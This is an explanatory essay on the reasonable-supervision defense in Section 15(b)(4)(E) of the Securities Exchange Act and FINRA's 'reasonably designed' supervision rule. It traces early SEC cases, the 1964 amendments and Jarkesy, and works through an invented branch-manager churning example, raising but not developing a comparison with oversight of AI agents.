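# The reasonable-supervision defense and the "reasonably designed" standard in securities law, and whether they could govern the oversight of AI agents

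## Why securities law makes firms supervise, and where the defense came from

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discipline a brokerage firm, or the individual manager responsible, for failing reasonably to supervise someone who broke the securities laws. The same clause contains the reasonable-supervision defense, which lawyers also call a safe harbor. Roughly, a person has not failed to supervise if sensible procedures existed, they did their own part under those procedures, and they had no reason to think that others were ignoring them. The industry's own regulator also requires firms to run a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, whether or not anyone has yet done wrong.

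These rules address situations in which someone is responsible for work that others do, there is too much to check all of it, and the law has to decide how much checking is enough. People who oversee AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks through software tools, with little or no human action at each step) are in much the same position. Whether a rule of this kind could govern them depends a good deal on what Congress wanted it to do.

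### Firms, associated persons and supervisors

A broker trades securities for customers, a dealer trades them for its own account, and a firm that does either or both is called a broker-dealer. Broker-dealers must register with the SEC and join a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules of conduct for its members under SEC oversight. For most of the last century, the leading self-regulatory organizations were the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) succeeded the NASD in 2007.

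A firm's "associated persons" include its partners, officers, directors, branch managers and employees, and any person or company in a control relationship with it. Congress did not define "supervisor". It wrote only of someone "subject to his supervision", and Roberts (1992), in *Failure to Supervise Liability for Legal and Compliance Personnel*, a speech he gave as an SEC commissioner, complained that the legislative history offers little help with the phrase. In the simplest case, a branch manager supervises a salesman who works in that branch.

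### Paying for a wrong without a duty to prevent it

The common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case, distinguishes harming a person from failing to protect that person against someone else. Catalano's *Someone Should Have Done Something!*, a critical history of the supervision charge, illustrates the distinction with a manager who reviews a salesman's trades. A bad review leaves the customer without the protection a good one would give, but the salesman still causes the harm. Unless a statute or a contract requires the review, the manager is not liable for skipping it.

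The employer, on the other hand, is liable for the salesman's wrong because of their relationship, even if the employer was not at fault. This is called vicarious liability. The customer need not prove that the employer knew of the wrong, was careless, or caused it. Courts have reasoned that the rule gives employers a motive to supervise their staff and moves the loss from the victim to the business in which it arose. But the traditional rule does not create a duty to supervise. Nobody can sue an employer under it merely for failing to supervise, and an employer that supervised closely owes as much for a fraud it missed as one that never supervised at all.

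Vicarious liability also does not generally reach supervisors, because a supervisor is not the salesman's employer. The California Supreme Court held in *Malloy v. Fong* (1951) that the doctrine does not apply between a supervisor and subordinates. So the manager, often the person best placed to catch a fraud, could be liable to the firm for neglecting the job but generally not to anyone outside it. Fanto (2021) points out that the Exchange Act departed from both agency law and corporate law when it made supervisors directly liable for failing to supervise. Congress added this liability thirty years after passing the Act, and by then the SEC had spent some time trying to get the same result without a statute.

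### How the SEC improvised a duty to supervise

Before 1964, the Commission's main sanction was too severe for most of its cases. If anyone under a firm's control willfully broke the securities laws, the Commission could revoke the firm's registration, which in effect closed the business. It could also expel the firm from the NASD or an exchange, or suspend its membership for up to a year. But it could not bring a proceeding against the salesman who had committed the fraud unless he was registered himself.

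Supervision first appeared in the cases as a factor in deciding how severely to punish the firm. In *Bond & Goodwin* (1944), a salesman buying bonds for a corporate client misled the holders into selling, then disguised the trades to hide the profits. The firm argued that none of its officers had known, and said its main precaution had been to hire intelligent, experienced men and rely on their judgment. The SEC refused to excuse ignorance that resulted from the firm's own laxity, but it did not want to close a business over one salesman out of many, so it suspended the firm from the NASD for thirty days. It described supervision as a matter of "business prudence". The firm was liable because its salesman had cheated, and its poor supervision was a reason not to spare it a penalty.

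*E. H. Rollins & Sons* (1945) followed the same pattern with worse facts. Rollins was a large underwriter with five main offices and twenty-four smaller ones. The manager in St. Louis overcharged three charitable funds, invented trades, and "churned" accounts, trading them excessively to generate income. His regional superior in Chicago approved or fixed prices on the bonds and took 25 percent of the profit. Rollins argued that revocation would hurt many people who had known nothing of the misconduct. The commissioners replied that a large organization has a greater need for good internal controls because its senior people cannot see most of what goes on, and that those in authority must show "the utmost vigilance" at even a remote sign of irregularity. They offered to hold off revocation if both managers left the firm, although the regional manager had never appeared in the case. In the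 meantime, they suspended Rollins from the NASD for sixty days.

The SEC had a more general way to reach individuals, which was to name them as a "cause" of an order suspending a firm or revoking its registration. A firm that employed someone named as a cause could not stay in the NASD without the SEC's approval, so naming a manager could shut that person out of much of the industry. But if the manager's only fault was poor supervision, the SEC had to treat poor supervision as part of the violation, and so far it had considered poor supervision only when setting the penalty.

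In *Reynolds & Co.* (1960), the Commission declared that brokers and dealers "are under a duty to supervise". It cited its own earlier decisions in a footnote, but it had not stated the duty so strongly in any of them. It added that where a breakdown of supervision leads to fraud, the breakdown itself "constitutes participation" in the fraud. Over about five years, employees in the firm's Chicago, Minneapolis and California offices had made unauthorized trades, promoted uranium stocks while an assistant manager sold his own shares, and taken customers' money. In Carmel, the responsible partner had relied on the office manager, who had relied on the salesman. The Commission suspended the firm for thirty days and named the partners and managers as causes.

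The two *Sutro Bros.* decisions of 1963 applied the theory to people who, unlike some of the Reynolds partners, had not come close to joining in. In the first, nearly two dozen salesmen had helped customers borrow more from an outside lender than the credit rules allowed. The managing partner had banned the practice, held meetings and disciplined some of the offenders, and the SEC's staff conceded that there was no evidence he had arranged any of the loans. The Commission still said he should have set up "more specific and self-executing procedures". In the second, an office manager in Washington had asked for papers before approving sales of a block of a company's stock, but a salesman secretly working with the company's controlling shareholder had deceived him. The Commission accepted that the manager was not in on the scheme but found him a participant anyway, because the papers should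 have made him more suspicious. The penalties were light, as the firm received a fifteen-day suspension in each case and the two ran at the same time.

Catalano considers the legal basis for this tenuous because no federal statute contained a duty to supervise, and the SEC could not sanction a firm for breaching stock exchange rules or its own policies. He heads the broker-dealer practice at a large law firm and argues throughout for narrower liability, but he seems to be right about the text of the old provisions. All three decisions also rested on settlement offers, so the respondents had little reason to fully contest the theory. The nearest court ruling, *R. H. Johnson & Co. v. SEC* (1952), upheld discipline against a partner who dominated his firm, but the duty to supervise in that case came from an NASD rule.

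The practical problem was at least as serious as the legal one. The managing partner at Sutro had a policy and sometimes enforced it, but the law did not specify how much supervision would have been enough. He found out from the Commission only after the event, when a missing precaution is easier to see.

### What the Special Study found in the branch offices

Congress had meanwhile ordered a broad inquiry into the securities markets. The SEC (1963) published the results as the *Report of Special Study of Securities Markets*. According to an SEC news digest from that April, Chairman William Cary conceded that the Commission had not fully used its powers. The inquiry came during the postwar boom, when millions of new investors, many of them inexperienced, were buying from salesmen who were often just as new and worked in branches far from headquarters.

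The larger firms' supervisory systems depended on the branch manager. In one sample of 25 large firms, 24 required the manager to review every transaction every day. Opinions differed on how many salesmen one manager could supervise. One firm thought twelve was about right, while an executive at a bigger firm believed a competent manager could review the day's trades of sixty or seventy. Managers also had other duties, above all selling. In 88 percent of large firms, the manager of every branch also handled his own customers and earned commissions from them. One executive described the aim of supervision as balancing "the desire to make money against proper control".

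The Study describes a serious failure of supervision at Shearson, Hammill & Co. In 1960 and 1961 the firm's salesmen in California sold customers more than $3 million of shares in USAMCO, a new vending-machine company that was losing money, by telling them about earnings and acquisitions that did not exist. Shearson relied on its Los Angeles branch manager and its regional partner to prevent such conduct. Both had bought the stock at $1 a share, and in the spring and early summer of 1961 both sold at around $15, for profits of more than $63,000 and $40,000. The manager also held a sales meeting at which he gave his staff inflated figures to pass on. Throughout this period the head office in New York received a complete daily list of employees' trades in their own accounts, so it had evidence of the problem but did not examine it closely enough.

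Of the 25 large firms, 23 already used computers to list and sort trades. A partner at Bache & Co., which had about 1,500 salesmen, called the firm's machine "the monster" and said that supervision could not be done any other way. But the SEC's study found undetected churning at firms that ran the standard checks, and it pointed out that a monthly printout of accounts with more than $500 in commissions would miss a small account that a salesman was churning. Someone with skill and experience still had to take the time to read the output properly. Surprise audits of branches were also common, though 24 percent of large firms had none, and most audits checked the bookkeeping and paid little attention to how the staff sold.

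The Study acknowledged that "[n]o system of supervision can be expected to be totally effective" against every improper practice. It said firms should at a minimum direct their systems at the most frequent abuses: churning, misrepresentation and unsuitable recommendations. That concession matters for what followed because it came from the regulator's own inquiry, in a chapter that was otherwise hard on the industry. The Study proposed organizational remedies. It recommended that firms make one senior executive responsible for supervision, have managers of big branches sell less, and tighten control from the head office. It also recommended that the NASD and the exchanges set clearer standards and enforce them.

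### What Congress changed in 1964

Roberts recounts that in 1963 the SEC asked Congress for milder sanctions that it could fit to particular failings, and for the power to bring proceedings against individuals. In its report on the bill, *Securities and Exchange Commission legislation, 1963*, the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency (1963) agreed that the existing method was "awkward and may be unfair". To punish one employee, the SEC had to proceed against the whole firm, including the people who had done nothing wrong, so it sometimes punished nobody.

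The *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964* allowed the Commission to censure a firm or suspend its registration for up to twelve months, where before it could only revoke. The Commission could also censure, suspend or bar an individual after notice and a hearing, neither of which had been a right for people named as "causes" in the old cases. The amendments also added a ground for discipline, having "failed reasonably to supervise" another person who commits a violation. This gave the duty that the SEC had asserted in *Reynolds* some basis in the statute, although lawyers still argue over whether the clause creates a duty or only punishes the breach of one that comes from somewhere else.

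The SEC could bring the new charge against almost anyone associated with a firm, without showing that the supervisor knew of the violation. The adjacent clause, on aiding and abetting, covered only people who had acted willfully. A supervisor could lose the right to work in the industry for failing to act, so Congress had to define which failures would not count. The Senate committee said as much when it explained that a clear statement of the law became "more important" once the SEC could charge individuals directly.

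The Senate committee explained the defense with an example that Catalano quotes. A branch manager sets up appropriate procedures for supervising the staff, does what those procedures require of him, and has no reason to believe that anyone is disregarding them. He is not responsible "even if notwithstanding these precautions, one of his employees violates". The same goes for partners at the head office when the violation happens in a distant branch, though the managing partners must see to it that proper procedures exist and that people follow them. Unlike *Sutro* and the other earlier cases, the example describes in advance what supervision will be enough, though words like "appropriate" leave plenty to argue about.

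The defense encouraged firms to supervise well because it took their care into account, whereas vicarious liability applies however careful a firm has been. Hugh Owens, an SEC commissioner, told a Chicago audience in 1965 that Congress had "encouraged" firms to build comprehensive procedures, because a firm that had good ones and applied them properly could not be found to have failed to supervise. It is less clear how much the defense protected firms. Catalano reads the amendments as releasing a firm from liability for its employees' violations when its supervision was reasonable. The Senate report he cites seems to conflict with that reading, since the committee also wrote that the new clause would not limit the SEC's existing power to discipline a firm for any violation by an associated person. On that view, a well-run firm could defeat the supervision charge and still be disciplined for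 the salesman's fraud. The individual supervisor did not face this second liability and so was better protected.

Fanto and Catalano also disagree somewhat about whom Congress mainly had in mind. Fanto argues that lawmakers and regulators set out to protect customers by strengthening on-site supervisors, especially branch managers. Catalano argues that Congress focused on the firm and its supervisory system, and that the SEC soon abandoned that design. The record partly supports both. The Senate committee said the clause's primary purpose was to reach "more directly" supervisors who neglect their responsibilities, but the defense's first requirement is that the firm had procedures and a system for applying them, which are management's job in all but the smallest firms.

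In 1965, the NASD required every member firm to keep written supervisory procedures and name the people who would carry them out, though the firm kept final responsibility. The NASD added the phrase "reasonably designed" to that rule in 1988.

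## What Section 15(b)(4)(E) says, element by element

Congress wrote the charge in 1964 and has changed it little since, apart from renumbering it and adding statutes to its list. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, puts the charge and the defense in one subparagraph, so they are easy to confuse. An invented case helps to distinguish them.

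Ruiz manages a brokerage firm's branch in Tucson and supervises twelve salesmen. The firm's written procedures require her to review the previous day's trades each morning. She also gets a monthly computer report of accounts that have paid unusually high commissions for their size, and she has to call each customer on it and record the answers. One of her salesmen, Keane, is churning the account of a retired teacher. The account appears on the March report and Ruiz calls the teacher, but Keane has coached him, and he says that he approves every trade. She makes a note and clears the account. The firm's auditors had checked her reviews the previous autumn and found them in order. In August the teacher's daughter reads one of the statements and complains to the SEC.

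### The charge

The SEC needs a predicate violation, meaning a breach of the securities laws by the supervised person. Keane committed one, because churning is a form of fraud. The relevant laws are the main securities statutes, the Commodity Exchange Act, the rules under all of these, and the rules of the board that regulates municipal bond dealers. FINRA's rules do not count, so if Keane had broken only a FINRA rule or a firm policy, the SEC would have no supervision case against Ruiz, however little she had done. FINRA might have one under its own Rule 3110, which applies whether or not anyone has broken the law.

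The supervised person's violation does not have to be deliberate, at least as the statute is worded. Congress put "willfully" in the adjoining provisions on people who violate the law and people who help them, but left it out of the phrase about the supervised person. A clerk's careless breach of a record-keeping rule would seem to satisfy this element.

The violator must be "another person". If Ruiz, like many branch managers, has customers of her own and churns their accounts, she is the violator, and the supervision charge falls on whoever was supposed to supervise her. The violator need not work for the firm. Catalano cites the second *Sutro* case, in which the firm and its office manager accepted that they had to check whether a customer's share sales complied with the registration rules.

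That person must also be "subject to his supervision". The SEC read this phrase broadly in its 1992 report on John Gutfreund's Salomon Brothers, where, as Roberts explained, it asked whether the alleged supervisor had enough "responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct". It left the phrase's meaning unsettled when it split evenly over a general counsel named Urban, a result Kelley Drye described in *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer*. Ruiz has no argument on this point because she is Keane's line manager. She would have an argument if Keane only borrowed a desk in Tucson and answered to a manager in Phoenix.

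Finally, the supervisor must have "failed reasonably to supervise, with a view to preventing violations". The word "reasonably" makes this a standard of care, much like negligence. The SEC does not have to show that Ruiz knew about the churning, suspected it or made money from it, and her ignorance alone is not a defense. Congress required more of the SEC in a later provision on insider trading. The SEC can fine someone who controls an insider trader only if it establishes one of two things. Either the person knowingly or recklessly disregarded a likely violation and took no proper steps to stop it, or the person knowingly or recklessly failed to maintain a policy that the law required and the failure substantially contributed to the trading.

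Section 15(b)(4)(E) contains no such language about contribution, and the SEC has relied on its absence. Suppose Ruiz never telephoned the teacher. She could fairly point out that he would have lied to her anyway. The firm in *Paine, Webber, Jackson & Curtis* (1969) argued something similar, and the Commission replied that it was enough for the supervisory failures to exist "in the very area in which violations occurred". This makes some sense, because almost anyone who skips a check can claim afterwards that the check would have failed. But it means the SEC can discipline a supervisor for an omission that made no difference to the customer.

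The Commission can impose a sanction for failure to supervise only if it also finds, on the record and after a chance for a hearing, that the sanction is in the public interest.

### Clause (i): the procedures and the system

Under the defense, "no person shall be deemed to have failed reasonably to supervise" another if two conditions are both met. Clause (i) requires established procedures, and a system for applying them, that "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect, insofar as practicable," a violation of that kind by the supervised person.

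Clause (i) requires both procedures and a system for applying them. Ruiz's firm has a computer that produces the monthly report, a manager whose job is to read it, and auditors who check that she does. If the manual described the report but nobody at head office had programmed the computer to print it, the firm would have a procedure with no means of carrying it out, and nobody could rely on clause (i).

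Under "would reasonably be expected," the test is what a sensible person would have expected of the monthly report and the telephone calls when the firm adopted them, before the fraud. Keane's success in getting past them shows only that they were imperfect. If that were enough to defeat the defense, the defense would be worthless, since nobody needs it until a violation has occurred. The Senate committee made the same point about individuals when it wrote, in a passage Catalano quotes, that a supervisory employee is "not an absolute guarantor" of other people's conduct.

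The procedures have to "prevent and detect" violations, so a firm that relied entirely on an audit every two years would have trouble meeting this requirement. An audit may find churning eventually, but it does little to stop it in the meantime. The telephone calls do some of both, since a salesman who knows his manager will call the customer has a reason to behave.

"Insofar as practicable" makes cost and feasibility relevant. Suppose the SEC's lawyers argue that the firm should have had someone listen to every conversation between its salesmen and their customers, which would have caught Keane coaching the teacher. Ruiz can answer that no firm with hundreds of salesmen could have hired enough people to do that. She would have a harder time if the lawyers proposed something cheap, such as sending the customer a letter after the call listing the year's commissions.

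Catalano would give firms much more discretion. In his view, management's honest and rational decision about what was practicable should arguably settle the matter, as it does under the business judgment rule, by which courts decline to second-guess directors' honest decisions. He even suggests that a firm could disregard an unreasonable demand in a self-regulatory organization's rules. It isn't clear that the statute goes that far, because "reasonably be expected" is an objective phrase, and management could sincerely believe in a system that no competent outsider would have expected to work.

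The end of the clause ties the test to "any such violation by such other person". If Keane had instead left the commissions alone and persuaded the teacher to write checks to a company that Keane secretly owned, a report on commissions would not have caught it. If the firm had nothing in place to catch salesmen diverting customers' money, its excellent controls on churning would not satisfy clause (i), and Ruiz's careful telephone notes would not help her do so. The same words can also help a firm, because a gap in its procedures for municipal bonds has no bearing on whether it should have caught Keane churning a stock account.

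### Clause (ii): the supervisor's own part

Clause (ii) concerns the conduct of the person charged, who must have "reasonably discharged the duties and obligations incumbent upon him" under the procedures and system, and must have had no reasonable cause to believe that others were failing to comply with them.

Ruiz's duties come from the firm's own arrangements, so she can find out in advance what she has to do by reading the manual. Nobody can fault her later for not visiting the teacher at home, unless the procedures called for home visits or something she learned made one necessary. An employee with a small part has small duties. Roberts mentions a 1989 case in which the SEC cleared a branch's administrative manager partly because of the "limited scope" of his job, even though his work had not been faultless.

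"Reasonably" also applies to performance. If the manual told Ruiz to finish her calls by the fifth of the month and she rang the teacher on the eighth, she would probably keep the defense, but she would lose it if she never rang him. The case is harder if she rings on time, the teacher cannot name a single stock he owns, and she writes "customer OK" without following up. She has completed the step in the manual, but it would be difficult to call her performance reasonable.

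The final condition is that the supervisor had no reasonable cause to believe that other people were failing to comply with the procedures. Suppose the firm lets Ruiz hand the calls to a deputy. In February she looks through the deputy's log and sees the same sentence entered for all thirty customers. She then has reasonable cause to believe that the deputy is inventing the entries, and she cannot keep relying on them, even if she never draws that conclusion herself.

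Read literally, this condition covers signs that people are ignoring the procedures, which is narrower than signs of fraud. If Keane turned up in a car he could not afford, Ruiz would learn nothing about whether the deputy was making calls. She would still be unwise to ignore it, because decent procedures will require a manager to follow up red flags, and looking into the car would then be one of her duties under the first part of the clause.

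Catalano reads clause (i) as being about the firm and clause (ii) as mostly about individuals. The rules of the SEC and the self-regulatory organizations require the firm to have procedures, and the firm then assigns the work. This correctly describes who does what, but the word "and" joins the clauses, so an individual needs both. Ruiz could make every call and still lose the defense because someone in New York had designed a poor system that she had no power to change. Firms need clause (ii) as well. If the auditors had reported that half the firm's managers were skipping their calls and head office had ignored the report, a good manual would not save the firm.

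### Who has to prove what

The SEC's enforcement staff must prove that Keane committed a violation, that Ruiz was responsible for him, and that she failed to supervise him reasonably. They must show that each element is more likely true than not, which is the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard the Supreme Court approved for the agency's disciplinary hearings in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981).

Congress did not say who must prove the defense. Courts usually expect people who rely on a statutory exception to show that it covers them, so Ruiz would have to produce the manual, the reports and her notes. But there is a reasonable argument that the staff should have to disprove the defense. The words "no person shall be deemed to have failed" read more like a partial definition of failure than an excuse for it, and if so, they may define an element of the charge. In most cases the burden of proof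 will not matter much, because the evidence for the defense also shows that the supervisor behaved reasonably. It would matter if evidence were missing, for example if Ruiz had thrown away her notes and the teacher had since died.

A supervisor who loses the defense can still win the case. Catalano points out that Congress imposed no liability for failing to meet the two conditions. If the firm's system is deficient, Ruiz can't use the safe harbor, but the staff must still prove that she supervised unreasonably, and she can reply that she did all that anyone could expect of a manager in her position. This is her main protection against the unfairness of having her defense depend on head office's work.

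The SEC does not seem to respect the distinction. In *Paine, Webber* the Commission wrote that the section "requires reasonable supervision" and then restated the two conditions as if they described how to meet that requirement. It also said that Congress had merely codified the standards in the Commission's older decisions, including *Reynolds*. Catalano objects strongly because "utmost vigilance" is far harder to satisfy than what is reasonable and practicable. Roberts, describing the SEC's practice in 1992, listed just two questions, whether the person was a supervisor and whether the person performed reasonably. This approach makes the defense part of a general inquiry into reasonableness, so the supervisor loses some of the certainty that a safe harbor should give.

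### Why a well-run firm can still face discipline

On the original facts, in which Ruiz did her job and the firm's system was sound, Ruiz is not liable, but her employer is protected only from the supervision charge.

The defense applies only to subparagraph (E), because it opens with the words "For the purposes of this subparagraph (E)". Subparagraph (D) separately allows the SEC to discipline a firm if any associated person "has willfully violated" the securities laws. Keane is an associated person and he churned the account on purpose, so the SEC can censure or suspend the firm for what he did. Subparagraph (D) has no exception for a firm that supervised him well. Catalano compares this to vicarious liability.

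The section's opening words also expose the firm, because they let the SEC sanction it if the firm "or any person associated with" it has failed reasonably to supervise. Suppose Ruiz stopped making her calls in June, shortly after a clean audit, and nobody at head office could have known. Catalano's account of clause (ii) would protect the firm, because it had no reason to suspect her. But he also acknowledges that the section makes a firm answerable for an associated person's failure to supervise as well as its own.

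Congress left the SEC's power under (D) intact, as the Senate committee's report confirmed. SEC Chairman Cary told a House subcommittee in February 1964 that firms would stay responsible for their staff. He expected the Commission to act against both the firm and the individual in nearly all cases, and against the individual alone only in the "relatively unusual case" where the firm clearly deserved no sanction.

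Catalano nonetheless argues that Congress meant a firm with a reasonable system to escape discipline, which would fall only on the wrongdoer, any accomplices, and any supervisor who had neglected an assigned task. The wording of the statute weighs against this reading, and he concedes in a footnote that vicarious liability under (D) "might be appropriate notwithstanding subparagraph (E)". His reading is still attractive as an account of incentives, because a firm that expects punishment for Keane's fraud either way has less to gain from spending money on telephone calls.

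A well-run firm can still appeal to the public interest, which the SEC must consider before it imposes any sanction. Good supervision is a strong reason for leniency, as it was in the 1940s, but it doesn't entitle the firm to leniency. The defense fully protects firms in a narrower set of cases, where (D) does not apply because the wrongdoer is a customer or other outsider, or because an employee's violation was not willful. Willfulness is a low bar in this field, however. The SEC has generally treated a violation as willful if the person intended the act, whether or not they knew it was illegal.

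Ruiz herself has no liability under (D) for what Keane did, so if she has the defense, her case is over.

### Investment advisers and controlling persons

In 1975, Congress extended the charge to investment advisers, who are paid for advice about securities. Section 203(e)(6) of the Investment Advisers Act repeats the charge and both conditions of the defense in almost the same words, so the analysis would be the same if Ruiz managed a team of advisers instead of salesmen. The main difference is the source of the duty to have procedures. Advisers have no equivalent of FINRA, and their duty comes from an SEC rule that has required registered advisers to keep written compliance policies since 2003. Catalano notes that when the SEC adopted the rule, it treated the first condition of the defense as a matter for the advisory firm, not its staff.

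Only the SEC can bring a charge under either provision, so the teacher can't use them to recover his losses. He would instead sue Keane for fraud, and he could add the firm as a defendant under Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That section makes anyone who controls a violator liable "jointly and severally" with the violator, so the teacher could collect the whole sum from the firm unless the firm "acted in good faith" and did not directly or indirectly induce the violation.

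Several courts treat "good faith" as a question about supervision rather than honesty. In the leading case, *Hollinger v. Titan Capital Corp.* (1990), a representative of a brokerage firm had taken money that investors gave him to invest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the investors did not have to prove that the firm took part in the fraud. The firm had to prove good faith, and a broker-dealer could do so only by showing that it had maintained and enforced a reasonable system of supervision. Some other courts, including the Second Circuit in New York, also require the investor to show that the controlling person was in some sense a culpable participant.

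So in the Ninth Circuit, Ruiz's firm would use much the same evidence against the teacher as against the SEC. The firm would clearly have to prove the defense under Section 20(a), but whether it would have to under Section 15(b)(4)(E) is open to argument. Even if it proved its good faith, it could still have to pay as Keane's employer, because *Hollinger* also held that Section 20(a) leaves ordinary vicarious liability in place. According to Catalano, the prevailing view is that the good-faith defense protects individuals and not companies. Congress seems to have made nearly the same division between individuals and companies in 1964, whether or not it intended to.

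### Sanctions, forum and the right to a jury

If the SEC proves its case against a firm, it can censure the firm, limit its activities, or suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it entirely. It can also censure an individual, limit their activities, or suspend them for up to twelve months. The most severe sanction for an individual is a bar from the industry, which can cover work for investment advisers as well as brokers. Since 1990 the SEC has also been able to impose fines in its own proceedings.

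The SEC can bring the charge only in those proceedings. Its *Division of Enforcement Approach to Forum Selection in Contested Actions* (2015), written by the enforcement staff, says so and adds that controlling-person liability can be pursued only in federal district court. The likely reason is the wording of the statute. The SEC goes to court over violations of the securities laws, but Section 15(b)(4)(E) lists a ground for disciplining people the SEC already regulates and, as Catalano emphasizes, does not order anyone to do anything. An administrative law judge within the agency hears the evidence and issues an initial decision. The Commission can review that decision, and the respondent can then go to a federal court of appeals.

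No jury takes part at any stage, and since 2024 that has put contested fines in doubt. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, of fraud. One of the agency's own judges found him liable, and he faced a penalty of $300,000 (FindLaw, 2024). The SEC could choose where to bring such cases because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had given it the same power to seek penalties in-house as in court (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. The Court reasoned that civil penalties exist to punish and deter, so they are the kind of remedy for which the Seventh Amendment requires a jury trial (Skadden, *Supreme Court Holding That SEC Actions Seeking Civil Penalties*, 2024). It rejected the SEC's argument that the fraud claims fell within an exception for "public rights", which agencies may decide themselves.

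*Jarkesy* was a fraud case, and its ruling may not cover a failure to supervise. The SEC's best argument is that Congress created a new duty, since the common law, as Catalano describes it, never recognized a general duty to supervise, and that *Atlas Roofing* (1977) allowed an agency to impose fines without a jury under a new workplace-safety law. Ruiz would reply that a fine punishes her just as it punished Jarkesy, that failing to take reasonable care is a very old kind of claim, and that the SEC has to prove Keane's fraud as part of its case against her. Her argument looks stronger, given how much weight the Court put on the purpose of the penalty in *Jarkesy*, though the Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*.

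If she is right, the SEC could not impose a contested fine for failing to supervise unless Congress changed the law, because it cannot bring a supervision charge in district court. By contrast, it could have taken the fraud claim against Jarkesy to district court and tried it before a jury. The SEC could sue Ruiz in court for aiding Keane, but it would have to prove that she acted knowingly or recklessly. It could also try Section 20(a), which Congress opened to the agency in 2010, if she had enough control over Keane. Settlements would be less affected, since a respondent who agrees to pay can give up the right to a jury.

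The SEC's authority to seek suspensions and bars in its own forum is more secure. In January 2026 Christopher Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, dismissed a suit by Michael and David Sztrom, whom the SEC was trying to bar for life from the advisory industry. According to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026), he held that *Jarkesy* limits civil penalties in that forum but leaves the agency free to pursue suspensions and bars there. Cooley's *SEC in the Courts* (2026) counted this as the agency's second such victory since *Jarkesy*.

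The SEC's victory has limits. Regulatory Oversight's *DC Federal District Court Confirms Jarkesy Does Not Bar SEC From Seeking* (2026) noted that the judge also held that the jury-trial claim belonged in a court of appeals, and only after the SEC had issued a final order, so a higher court may have to decide the point again. The SEC was also following up on an earlier federal court case that the Sztroms had settled. In a contested supervision case, the agency would have to find all the facts itself, which would give a respondent somewhat more grounds to object.

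The Supreme Court ruled on agency fines again in June 2026, in a dispute between the Federal Communications Commission and two telephone companies. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), an agency may assess a penalty without a jury as long as nobody has to pay until a jury has tried the case anew. By contrast, someone fined by the SEC can appeal only to judges who review the agency's record, and gets no new trial. Congress could rewrite the SEC's powers on the FCC's model. Until it does, if Ruiz had skipped her calls and contested the case, the SEC could probably still suspend her for six months, but she would have a good chance of defeating a fine.

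## What "reasonably designed" requires of a supervisory system

Ruiz's firm would have needed something like its monthly commission report even if Congress had not written the defense. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every member firm to establish and maintain a system for supervising its associated persons that is "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with the securities laws and FINRA's own rules. The firm must also have written procedures that meet the same standard, and it must enforce them.

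FINRA leaves much of the design to the firm but sets a minimum. For each type of business, the firm must name a registered principal (a manager who has qualified to run that business) with authority to supervise it. It must assign every registered person to a particular supervisor and make reasonable efforts to find out whether its supervisors have the necessary experience or training. Its written procedures must give each supervisor's title, location and responsibilities. The firm must keep a record of its supervisors' names and the dates they served for at least three years, so that an investigator can work out who supervised a particular office at a particular time.

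With narrow exceptions, supervisors may not supervise themselves or report to people they supervise. The firm also needs procedures to stop conflicts of interest from compromising the system, such as when a salesman brings in a lot of revenue or the supervisor earns money from the salesman's trades. The regional manager at Rollins in the 1940s had such a conflict, because he took a quarter of the profit on bond sales whose prices he approved.

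The firm keeps "final responsibility for proper supervision." By naming Ruiz, it lets FINRA know whom to ask about Keane, but if she stops making her calls, the firm can't defend itself by saying that supervision in Tucson was her job.

### A duty that applies before anything goes wrong

The defense in Section 15(b)(4)(E) matters only after somebody has broken the securities laws and the SEC has asked who was supervising, but Rule 3110 applies all the time. Suppose a FINRA examiner visits Tucson in January, before Keane has touched the teacher's account, and finds that the firm has no means of spotting excessive trading. The SEC has no supervision case because there is no underlying violation, but FINRA can discipline the firm straight away, without finding a customer who lost money.

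FINRA's rule also covers more ground, since the system has to address FINRA's own rules as well as the statutes. But FINRA's enforcement staff have to prove that the system fell short, and Keane's fraud alone would not prove it. A firm breaches Rule 3110 if its system is inadequate, even when all its salespeople are honest, and does not breach it merely because one of them commits fraud.

The teacher could not sue in court for a breach. *See No Evil, Hear No Evil, Don't Get Sued* (Wenger, 2005) traces how the courts came to refuse such claims under the NASD's version of the rule. In *Jablon v. Dean Witter & Co.* (1980), for instance, the Ninth Circuit held that investors had no right to sue over the NASD's rules. But most firms require their customers to agree to arbitration, where such claims are common. Customers brought almost 6,000 of them in 2003 and 2004. Arbitrators therefore judge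 firms' supervision too, but they need not give reasons, and their awards do little to clarify the standard.

### From "to assure compliance" to "reasonably designed"

At the time of the Special Study, the NASD's rule, as Catalano quotes it, required a firm to "supervise all his transactions", meaning those of every registered salesman. A partner, executive or branch manager had to endorse each transaction in writing. The rule was clear, but the Study found that most charges under it concerned the mechanics of initialing trades and checking letters. The NASD had no procedure for judging whether a firm's supervision worked.

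The 1965 version of the NASD's rule introduced written procedures. The NASD's *Proposed Amendments to Article III, Section 27* (1988) reproduces its text, under which the procedures had to enable the firm to supervise its people properly "to assure compliance" with the law. Read literally, this is a severe standard, because any violation suggests that the procedures had not assured compliance. The words can also be read more mildly, as making compliance the aim of supervision without requiring the firm to guarantee it. Congress had used much more forgiving language a year earlier, when it asked what procedures "would reasonably be expected" to do "insofar as practicable". For more than twenty years, a firm whose system was good enough for the statutory defense could still, on the severe reading, have breached the NASD's rule.

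The NASD reopened the rule in the late 1980s for a different reason. It worried that salesmen were working in places their firms did not regularly inspect, with no qualified manager overseeing them directly. Its February 1988 draft addressed this with a long list of specific duties and kept the word "assure". The NASD received forty-four comment letters, and the revised text it sent to its members for a vote that summer required only that the system be "reasonably designed to achieve compliance".

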